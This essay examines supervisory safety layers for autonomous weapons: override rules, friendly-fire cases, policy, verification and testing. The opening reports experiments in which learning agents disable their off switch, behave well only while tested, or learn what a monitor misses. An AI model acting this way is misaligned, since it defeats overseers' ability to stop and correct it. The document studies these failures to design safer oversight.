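Evolution strategies try variations of a policy and keep whatever earns the most reward overall. Here, that produced a policy that behaves well during testing and cheats afterwards. Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 training runs. No algorithm settled on working honestly in the real task, which would have earned a reward of 2.

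Langlois and Everitt conclude that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable because the supervisor keeps catching them, which makes the flaw in the rewards obvious. Similarly, if an armed robot's controller keeps proposing forbidden strikes, the log will show that it needs retraining, but the robot depends completely on the supervisory layer to stop those strikes. A controller trained to reduce its vetoes might have learned the law, or it might have learned what the layer fails to detect, and the veto count alone wouldn't show which. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment that supports the second possibility, in which a learner found inputs that defeated a learned filter on its actions.

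Another drawback of ignoring interventions is that a robot can also ignore damage to its own control. In a second test, a simulated agent could drink whisky, which gave it a small reward but made many of its later moves random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, which had left their off switch alone, drank the whisky, while ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided it but disabled the switch. These algorithms don't distinguish a veto from a damaged steering system, because in both cases the robot does something other than what its controller chose.

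Engineers can train a robot to adapt to damage but not to vetoes by choosing which action to record in its training data. After a veto, they should record the action the robot carried out, so that Q-learning ignores the intervention. After damage, they should record the action the controller attempted, so that the robot learns what its damaged hardware now does. This works only if the change to the action depends on the action the controller chose, and not on an inspection of its whole policy like the supervisor's test above.

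The evidence comes from very small problems. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a limited number of situations with a stored value for each action, whereas a controller that works from camera images uses a neural network. *AI Safety Gridworlds* says that unmodified policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, aren't safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods are easy to repair.

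An armed force can avoid much of the problem by not letting the controller learn in the field. Orseau and Armstrong note that the difficulty arises when a robot learns while people are interrupting it, and that engineers can finish the training before adding interruptions. The black box would then record the vetoes, and people would decide what the next version should learn from them. Deleting the vetoed episodes before retraining would skew the training data, because only the attacks the layer let through would remain, including violations it missed, and the controller would learn from those as if they were successes.

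## Deciding who may override the veto

In Arkin's design, one operator can stop a shot that the ethical governor has approved, and two people together can force a shot that it has vetoed. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that the power to stop a shot is "like a big red button that says 'don't shoot' on it". The *responsibility advisor*, the part of the software that briefs operators before a mission, also manages both kinds of override.

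### The permission-to-fire variable

The governor controls the weapons through a variable called *permission-to-fire*. The robot can use its weapons only while the variable is true. An override reverses the value the governor has set.

| Governor's setting | Operator's override | Result | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Cannot fire | The veto stands |
| Do not fire | Yes | Can fire | People force the shot |
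| May fire | No | Can fire | The approved shot goes ahead |
| May fire | Yes | Cannot fire | The operator stops the shot |

In logic this is an *exclusive OR*, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

Arkin and colleagues made it much harder to force a shot than to stop one. To stop it, a single operator acts from the console, at once and without reading any explanation first. To force it, people have to do the following:

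- The operator reads a list of the rules that the shot would break, with the reason for each and, on request, the law behind it. The software also warns if no obligation covers the target.
- The operator ticks off each of those rules separately.
- Two authorised people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, each send a coded message, in the right order. Neither message may come from the robot's own launching platform.
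- The software logs the override and reports it immediately to the military's lawyers and to international authorities.

An override also changes who is responsible for the robot's actions. Arkin and colleagues treat the robot from then on as an extension of the soldier, and the people who issued the command take full responsibility.

The report goes out after the override is granted, so it cannot block a shot, but Arkin hoped it would deter illegal attacks. That is plausible if an outside body receives the report, but less so if only lawyers on the same side do. The magazine's account mentions only military lawyers.

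Arkin's team built a prototype of the pre-mission briefing, but their paper describes the override procedure only as a design. In the briefing, the operator logs in, picks a mission, accepts its obligations one at a time, reads any prohibitions that have changed since training and types their name. For the test, an experimenter played a new user on two missions, and the advisor displayed the right rules both times. The test did not measure whether users think about what they are accepting, and they may not, since people often click through software licences without reading them. The team was still running experiments on whether advised users follow the law more closely.

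### Two stops that make a shot

The exclusive OR has a dangerous flaw. Suppose the governor has approved a shot at a truck when a child runs up to it. The operator and the governor react half a second apart. The last column shows a safer formula, explained below.

| Moment | Governor's setting | Operator's override | Exclusive OR | Separate signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the child appears | May fire | Off | Can fire | Can fire |
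| The operator presses the button | May fire | On | Cannot fire | Cannot fire |
| The governor withdraws permission | Do not fire | On | **Can fire** | Cannot fire |

When the operator and the governor both try to stop the shot, their combined inputs enable the weapon. I infer this hazard from the published truth table, not from a test of a working system, and Arkin and colleagues don't discuss it.

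The two-person rule might not catch the error. When the operator pressed the button, the governor's setting was "may fire", so the press counted as a stop and needed no second person. The governor's setting then changed, which reversed the result without anyone issuing a new override. If the governor had withdrawn permission before the operator pressed the button, the press would have counted as an attempt to force the shot. Software that applied the two-person rule to every press would reject it, but software that only evaluated the formula would enable the weapon.

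The paper's text describes the emergency stop as setting the variable to false, which is the right behaviour, but its formula reverses the variable. A programmer who followed the formula would build in the hazard.

The remedy is to give stopping and forcing separate signals. Let G be the governor's permission, S a stop from any operator and V a valid two-person command to force the shot. Then

can fire = ¬S ∧ (G ∨ V).

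A stop now takes priority over everything else, regardless of the order in which the signals arrive. S should stay on until somebody deliberately clears it, because otherwise the governor's next approval could re-enable the weapon. V should apply to one target, expire quickly and lapse as soon as the shot would break a rule that nobody has waived. For example, if two people have waived the cemetery rule for one group of soldiers, the waiver should lapse when a school bus pulls up beside them.

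### Should anyone be able to force a shot?

Without V, the formula becomes G ∧ ¬S. People can then only make the robot more restrained, and the system can err only by failing to fire. Arkin and colleagues don't generally recommend using the override to force a shot, and they write that "it may be wise to omit it entirely" so that operators can't use it to break the laws of war.

Arkin's team kept the option of overriding the veto because of Walzer, who thought that a statesman facing an imminent catastrophe might have to override the rules of war and carry the guilt. They wanted the robot itself to obey the laws strictly, whatever the consequences, and left any such exception to humans. But in an emergency of that kind, a government whose robot refused to fire could still act with other weapons, aimed by people.

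A more ordinary reason for an override is a false veto, such as when an outdated map makes the governor block a lawful attack. It is better to correct the map and have the governor check the attack again, because this fixes the factual error and keeps the rule in force. The correction should also require two people, or it becomes an easier way around the veto than the override.

One of the two missions in the advisor's test is a good argument for leaving out the power to override the veto. It re-enacted a video in which an Apache helicopter fires on three men planting a bomb and wounds one of them. The pilot is then instructed to kill the wounded man, which Arkin and colleagues present as a likely violation of the laws of war. A two-person rule protects against one person's rashness or mistake, but it would not have helped here, because the second person gave the order and the pilot agreed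 to the shot.

### Matthias's objection

The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, considers the whole idea of an ethical governor "misleading and dangerous". He objects mainly to the comparison with the steam engine, which he thinks hides a clash of interests.

The armed force that commissions an ethical governor also writes its rules and decides when to switch it off. Yet the force wants to destroy its targets, and the governor sometimes prevents that for the benefit of strangers. The owner of a steam engine has no such conflict with its governor, because an engine that runs too fast can wreck itself. Matthias argues that the armed force's conflict of interest undermines effective control of the robot, and he also worries about democratic control of such systems. He discussed a related paper, *Is the Concept of an Ethical Governor Philosophically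 Sound?*, with Reisener and Lehr in the interview *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*. The title means that we would have to be talking about an alternative universe for the use of autonomous war robots to be defensible.

This objection applies directly to Arkin's override procedure, because both keys belong to the same chain of command and the operator and the superior probably want the same target destroyed. Giving the second key to a military lawyer who doesn't answer to the mission's commander would help. Removing the option to force a shot would help more, but the conflict would remain because the same people could still switch off a rule before the mission or alter the map.

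The clash is only partial, though. Arkin points out that armed forces have their own reasons to obey the law, including war crimes charges, the morale of their soldiers and the hostility of local people. A commander who doesn't want to bomb a funeral by mistake has the same interest in a working governor as the engine's owner. Interests diverge when the commander knows about the funeral and wants to attack anyway. Military law faces the same problem with human soldiers, and usually responds by having people outside the unit investigate and judge. Matthias's argument is therefore strong against a governor that its users control completely, but it doesn't show that a governor is useless to people who want to avoid mistakes.

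His concern about democratic control is still relevant. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new doctrine on how US forces choose targets but didn't publish it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. If the public can't read the doctrine, it is unlikely to see the database of constraints that a programmer derives from it. Publishing the constraints might help an enemy evade them, but a legislature's defence committee could inspect them in private.

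### When the human holds the veto

Many weapons reverse Arkin's arrangement: the machine proposes a shot and a person is supposed to catch its mistakes. In one version, "command by negation", the weapon fires unless its human overseer objects. This kind of supervision failed with the US Patriot air-defence system in 2003.

#### Two aircraft in eleven days

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Tornado didn't answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's crew fired in what they believed was self-defence.

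The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left the crew with a poorer picture of the airspace. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

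A minute is a long time in a latency budget, so more time alone might not have helped. The crew had little evidence independent of the system they were supposed to check, and their training gave them no reason to doubt that system.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had displayed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the battery's headquarters ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution, but didn't order anyone to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready. The people involved thought they were preparing for a decision, but readying the launchers had removed the last check on firing.

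In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust its software. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in a month, in view of about 60 batteries. This gave the system millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen. The task force recommended more operator involvement, but the Tornado case suggests that this helps only if operators also have better information.

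#### Automation bias

Psychologists call the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice *automation bias*. It causes errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where a person follows the machine's bad advice despite evidence against it. The decision to fire on the Tornado looks like an error of commission.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid and some without. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Many also followed a wrong recommendation from the aid even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. These were students at a desktop task, so the percentages don't carry over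 to soldiers. But the tendency seems to be general, because a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as novices.

Two follow-up experiments by the same group are relevant to Arkin's safeguards. In one, pairs of people were as likely as individuals to miss unflagged problems and to follow bad advice, which is discouraging for a two-person rule if both people look at the same screen. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow bad advice, but no less likely to miss unflagged problems. More encouragingly, people in the other experiment made fewer errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

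That result supports Arkin's idea of reporting overrides, but his report covers only cases in which somebody forces a shot. An operator who watches a bad shot go ahead and does nothing would generate no report. It would be fairer to also review a sample of the shots that operators let through.

The Patriot cases also show the limits of a safe default. Requiring consent before a weapon fires is safer than command by negation, because an inattentive operator then causes a delay instead of a death. But the crew that shot down the Tornado had consented to the launch. A human veto adds little unless the operator has evidence that the machine lacks, such as from a separate sensor or a call to the air controller, and enough time to use it.

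### What US policy requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't mean that a person must approve each shot. The requirements closest to a veto are more specific:

- If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area that its commander intended, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing.
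- Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching the system's functions on and off.
- The department must be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

The directive's policy section covers stopping a weapon but has no procedure for forcing a shot that the weapon's own software has refused. Arkin's two-person rule is stricter than anything in that section. Whoever forced such a shot would still have to obey the law of war and the rules of engagement.

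Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target only equipment. Supervision means that an operator can step in and stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage. The exemption's weakness is that limiting a weapon to equipment protects people only if the weapon identifies its targets correctly. In the Patriot cases, the system was meant to shoot at missiles, but three people died because it misidentified its targets.

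In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September. No new version had appeared by the end of that month, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a thousand cuts"), which relays a Washington Post investigation. The 2023 text is the one to use until the department publishes a replacement.

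The memorandum defines *controllability* as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon that fires on its own while somebody watches could meet that definition. The April targeting doctrine similarly describes future AI systems that start actions "with human monitoring", whereas today a human starts them. That would put more operators in the position of the Patriot crews. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

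The order also limits who else can hold a veto. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system that US forces depend on, or prevent its use. A manufacturer could presumably still sell a supervisory layer that the government had accepted, but couldn't keep a remote switch for stopping attacks it disapproved of.

In June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid revision. He asked what would protect troops and allies if the new text reduced operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. He also asked how the update would prevent friendly fire by autonomous systems (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026).

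### What states have agreed at the UN

As of December 2026, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so none requires an operator to be able to switch one off. The general duty to cancel an unlawful attack still applies. Talks on new rules take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so a single government can block a text.

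A draft that states discussed in Geneva in early September included a human check. According to RTVI, American and Russian diplomats removed a provision that a person should verify AI-chosen targets before a strike, along with requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable. Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which summarises the same Post investigation, describes the check as covering only certain targets. The investigation relies on documents and three unnamed people familiar with closed talks, and neither government answered the Post's questions.

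The convention's review conference ended on 21 November with a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, so it creates no duty to keep a human veto, though a later instrument could.

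Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had formally proposed negotiations. At the previous review conference, in 2021, the United States, Russia, India and Israel were the main states that prevented negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). China supported new law then, but only against using the weapons, which would have left it free to develop them.

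Governments that accept some form of human control also word it differently. The United Kingdom refers to "appropriate human oversight" and NATO to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. An operator with a stop button and no independent information could arguably satisfy either phrase. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under such a ban, an armed force couldn't field a robot that attacks people on its own, even if an operator could reliably stop it.

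## Testing whether the layer works

Arkin's team tested its prototypes mainly to show that the design could run. The team ran the ethical governor through a series of scenarios in its own simulator and described two in detail, the cemetery and the convoy. Because the same team wrote both the rules and the scenarios, the tests don't show how the governor would perform in a situation the team hadn't planned for.

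The test of the responsibility advisor was even smaller, with one experimenter and two missions. Arkin and colleagues based one mission on an Associated Press report from September 2006, when US forces declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. They treated that decision as the correct answer. A real case is better than an invented one, but a match shows only that the software produced the same decision as the military once. The team described the work as "proof of concept only".

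### Checking every path through the program

A test runs the software once on one set of inputs, so a few tests can easily miss a mistake that depends on the order of events. The published pseudocode for the governor's search for a release position contains such a mistake. The search records the least damage it has found, but at the end it compares the limit with the damage from the last position it examined. Suppose the limit is 2 and two positions would cause damage of 1 and 6. If the search examines the better position last, it accepts the weapon. In the opposite order it rejects the same weapon, a false veto. The prototype's code may not have had this mistake, but if it did, a couple of scenarios would reveal it only by luck.

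Model checking looks for such mistakes by following every path the program could take. Dennis and colleagues applied it to the consequence engine, the Bristol layer that simulates each action before the robot moves. They had to rewrite the engine in Java for their model checker. They also replaced the laboratory floor with a grid of 25 squares, because the checker can only check a finite number of situations. The hole was in the central square, and the robot and two simulated humans started along one side. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

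| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| The robot always reaches its goal | Proved |
| No human ever falls into the hole | Not proved, because the hole is sometimes between the robot and the human |
| If the robot believes a human is in danger and has a safe path to that human, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen in | Proved for each human |

Dennis and colleagues then exported the model to PRISM, a checker that calculates probabilities. Human 1 never fell into the hole, but human 2 had a 71.9% chance of falling in.

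The last property in the table is weaker than it sounds because it makes an exception whenever the robot has no safe path, and the robot's own first move often left it without one. The robot always moved to a far corner, the closest it could safely get to its goal, and this put the hole between the robot and human 2. The engine evaluates only one action ahead, so it didn't count this against the move.

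A weapon's supervisory layer could have the same fault. It might divert every bomb that can still turn away, but approve some releases too close to the target for the bomb to be diverted. Its designers should therefore also check the release decision, for example by verifying that the layer never approves a release unless the bomb could reach a safe diversion point.

Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes, such as a human in the hole. The checker explored all 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, combinations. It proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will put a human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. This is strong evidence that the rewritten engine follows its ranking of harms. The e-puck's original program chose actions by a weighted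 score, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

People still have to decide which properties are worth proving. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, present this as a challenge for their field because some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution. They also doubt that collecting every stakeholder's values would guarantee that the system is correct. The laws of war supply some properties for a weapon, such as never attacking a known hospital. But "never cause excessive harm" is no easier to specify for a model checker than for the governor.

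### What the robot believes and what is true

Dennis and colleagues summarise a related proof about autonomous vehicles. It shows that the software never carries out a plan marked as unethical in its memory unless it has no ethical plan, in which case it picks the least unethical one. If the perception software has labelled a clinic as a barracks, a plan to bomb it may not be marked as unethical, and the robot can then bomb the clinic without contradicting the proof.

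For the proof to protect anybody, two statements have to be true:

1. If the robot believes a plan is unethical and has an ethical one, it doesn't carry out the unethical plan.
2. If a plan is unethical, the robot believes that it is.

A model checker can prove from the program that the layer blocks every attack it flags as unlawful. Whether it flags every unlawful attack also depends on the sensors, the maps and the environment, so engineers have to test that. If the layer blocks every attack it flags but fails to flag 5% of unlawful attacks, it can let that 5% through, however good the proof is.

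The ETHAN system, which ranks plans by the principles they violate, relied on similar assumptions. According to Dennis and Fisher, the planning system had labelled each plan with the principles it affected before ETHAN started to reason. The developers also assumed that separate testing or verification had made the robot's ordinary operation ethical. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that there is no obvious way to implement the human understanding of ethical behaviour in a computer. Formal verification is still useful because it rules out one source of missed violations and lets testers concentrate on the labels.

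### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose the layer misses a share m of unlawful attacks. The chance that it stops all of n independent ones is (1 − m)<sup>n</sup>. Statisticians calculate a 95% upper bound on m by finding the value that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

(1 − m)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives m = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

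| Unlawful proposals tested, with no misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 35 | 8.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single success like the cemetery veto is compatible with almost any miss rate. RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests on a real vehicle, but its true miss rate there could still be as high as about 8%. The result therefore doesn't show that the system works better on a vehicle than in simulation, where 2.3% got through.

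Even 300 tests without a miss support only the claim that the layer's miss rate is below 1%. If a fleet's controllers proposed 500 unlawful attacks a year, a layer with a 1% miss rate would let about five through. A single miss in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the testers would need about 470 tests in total, with no second miss, to bring it back to 1%.

Only unlawful proposals count towards n. A thousand correctly approved attacks on tanks provide information about false vetoes but not about missed violations. The tests also have to be independent. If testers film ten scenes and make 30 small variations of each, the 300 results may provide little more information than ten tests, for which the bound is 26%. Running the cemetery scenario through the governor 300 times would count as one test, because the same evidence and rules always produce the same verdict.

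The count should also restart after a significant change to the software. Suppose the layer fails to stop an attack on a clinic in one of 300 tests, the engineers fix the fault, and the layer then passes all 300. The engineers have adapted the layer to those tests, so the formula no longer gives a valid bound. They need new test cases, ideally from people who haven't seen how the layer works.

### Where staged tests differ from combat

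If 2% of a controller's proposals were unlawful, testers would need about 15,000 proposals to collect 300 unlawful ones. They will usually have to stage the unlawful proposals instead, and the bound then applies to the staged cases.

Testers can stage some of the conditions the layer will face, but only those they think of. An actor who surrenders on a test range probably faces the camera and raises both hands, while a frightened soldier might lie flat in a ditch with a rifle still strapped to his back. Smoke and damage can degrade the robot's sensors, and an enemy who learns how the layer works can change tactics.

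Suppose that all 300 clean tests took place in clear air, but that in combat 20% of the unlawful proposals arise in smoke, where the layer misses 30% of them. The misses in smoke alone would then amount to 6% of all unlawful proposals, six times the bound from the tests. More tests in clear air would lower the bound without making the robot safer in smoke. The testers should report a separate result for each important condition, and shouldn't allow the robot to attack in conditions where the layer has little or no record.

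Simulators can produce thousands of cases cheaply, but they often idealise vision, movement, communication delays and the safety stop itself, according to Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of robots run by large learned models. They recommend running large, repeatable tests in a simulator, then checking whether the results hold under realistic changes to the sensor data, and then testing a complete robot. For dangerous physical tests, they suggest soft targets, low speed and force, and an emergency stop independent of the rest of the robot.

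An armed force could also run the layer, disconnected from the weapons, during missions that people control, and have lawyers review its verdicts later. The scenes would be real, which is a big advantage over a test range. But few of the proposals would be unlawful, and even the lawyers might not know what was inside a building. This method is better for measuring false vetoes than for showing that missed violations are rare.

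### Figures that belong together

A layer can do well on any single measure and still be useless or dangerous. Liu and colleagues want evaluations of these monitors to report five measures together: the gain in safety, success on harmless tasks, latency, how often the monitor intervenes, and how well recovery succeeds. Or's proposed set is similar and has a separate measure for interventions that arrive in time.

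The following results are invented. The layer has judged 200 unlawful and 800 lawful proposals, and the robot has flown 100 harmless missions with the layer and 100 without it.

| Measure | Result | What it would hide if reported alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful proposals that the layer blocked, changed or passed to a human | 190 of 200 | Some interventions came too late |
| Unlawful proposals for which it did so in time | 180 of 200 | The layer might block everything |
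| Lawful proposals it interrupted | 40 of 800 | The layer might block nothing |
| All proposals it interrupted | 230 of 1,000 | Whether the interruptions were right |
| Harmless missions completed | 70 with the layer, 90 without | Whether anybody was safer |
| Time to reach a decision | 0.4 seconds typically, 6 at worst | Whether the decision was right |
| Safe outcomes after an interruption | 207 of 230 | How many violations the layer never noticed |

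The first two rows differ by ten attacks that the layer judged correctly but too late. One definition counts an intervention as timely if the decision comes before the robot commits to the action. For a bomb in flight, testers should use the moment the stop takes effect instead of the moment of decision.

Or's formula for the first row needs another correction. It counts blocking, modifying and passing to a human as interventions, but omits switching to a backup controller, which Or's review lists as a possible decision. As written, the formula would count a correct switch as a missed violation.

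An attack can still be unlawful after the layer modifies it, so Or adds a score for the violations that remain. The score averages the size of the violation over every proposal and constraint. That makes sense for small excesses of speed or force, but it can obscure a rare, catastrophic violation. If one attack in 1,000 destroys a hospital, and the layer checks 20 constraints, a violation of size 1 adds only 0.00005 to the average. Anyone evaluating a weapon should also report each serious violation separately.

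All these figures depend on someone deciding which proposals were lawful. A panel of lawyers could decide this using the full facts of each staged scene, including facts hidden from the robot. They will disagree about some cases, as they might about the cemetery, and the report should state how many cases were disputed instead of dropping them. Because Or derives the measures from existing research and doesn't test them on a robot, nobody should treat them as a proven standard.

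Liu and colleagues also want evaluators to state how independent the monitor is from the controller, because testing the monitor alone wouldn't reveal a weakness the two share.

### What to record about each decision

The flight recorder from the section on correction after harm stores data continuously. For each proposed action, Or suggests a more specific record, so that investigators can reconstruct the decision and researchers can compare layers. An invented record for the missile shot at a truck outside a school might look like this.

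| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Observations | Camera images and map data, with the time of each |
| Proposed action | One missile at the truck, from a given position |
| Estimated situation | One enemy truck and no people, 40 metres from a school |
| Reliability of the estimate | Camera working, image 0.4 seconds old, certainty 0.93 |
| Constraints in force | The identification number of each active rule |
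| Decision | Veto |
| Substitute action | Continue the mission without firing |
| Timing | When the controller proposed the shot, when the layer decided, and the last moment to stop it |
| Explanation and versions | The rule that caused the veto, and the versions of the software and rules |

The raw observations matter because the estimated situation contains only what the software concluded. If the software overlooked a child behind the truck, the estimate won't include the child, but the camera images might show them. In a log without the images, a missed violation would look like a correct decision.

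The layer should record the attacks it approves as fully as the ones it blocks, because every missed violation is among the approvals. Liu and colleagues recommend keeping logs from the model's output to the physical result. An investigator could then tell a bad plan from a good plan that the robot carried out badly.

Engineers can test the log by trying to replay a decision from it. If the checker uses a language model, the log has to contain the constraints the model wrote at the time, because the model might write different ones during the replay.

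### Keeping the tested layer in place

Test results apply only to the version tested. A small change can reverse what a robot does, as it did in Vanderelst and Winfield's two-button game. About once a second, the robot's ethical layer compared five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, and pointing to either one.

In three experiments, a second robot played the human. Each action had a predicted value for the human (q<sub>h</sub>) and for the robot with the layer (q<sub>e</sub>). The experiments used the same program except for the line that combined these two values.

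| Version | Score for each action | When the human heads for the wrong button | When the human heads for the right button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q<sub>h</sub> | Points to the right one | Doesn't interfere |
| Competitive | q<sub>e</sub> | Goes to the right one itself | Goes to the right one itself |
| Aggressive | −q<sub>h</sub> | Does nothing | Points to the wrong one |

A tester who tried only cases in which the human headed for the wrong button would see the aggressive robot stand still and might think it was merely broken. Testing the prediction software would reveal no difference. Before a mission, operators should therefore rerun a set of known cases that includes both lawful and unlawful proposals, and check that the final decisions haven't changed.

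The experiments are also a good reason to protect the whole layer. The governor's two-key rule covers changes to its lasting constraints, but a change to the code that evaluates them could make every constraint useless. An armed force should protect the code, rules, maps and thresholds together. A common method is a digital signature, which lets the robot confirm that an approved person released the software and that nobody has changed it since. If the check fails, the robot should keep its weapons locked.

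Vanderelst and Winfield consider a similar safeguard, in which a robot has to authenticate its ethical rules with a secure server and shuts down if it can't. They think this is feasible but unlikely to deter determined designers or hackers. A signature also doesn't guarantee that the approved software is any good, because a manufacturer can write and sign an aggressive version.

They conclude that engineering alone can't prevent misuse, so laws and regulation are also needed. That is convincing, because the people who control the safeguards may be the ones who want the harmful version. Their broader claim, that building an ethical robot always makes an unethical one easier to build, applies best to a layer that predicts what is good for people and can impose its own actions. Tampering with a layer that can only veto may let unlawful attacks through, but it can't make the controller propose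 new ones.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. But each state conducts its own review and doesn't have to publish it. An outside inspector could compare the software on deployed robots with the version that passed the tests, then run cases that neither the manufacturer nor the armed force had seen.
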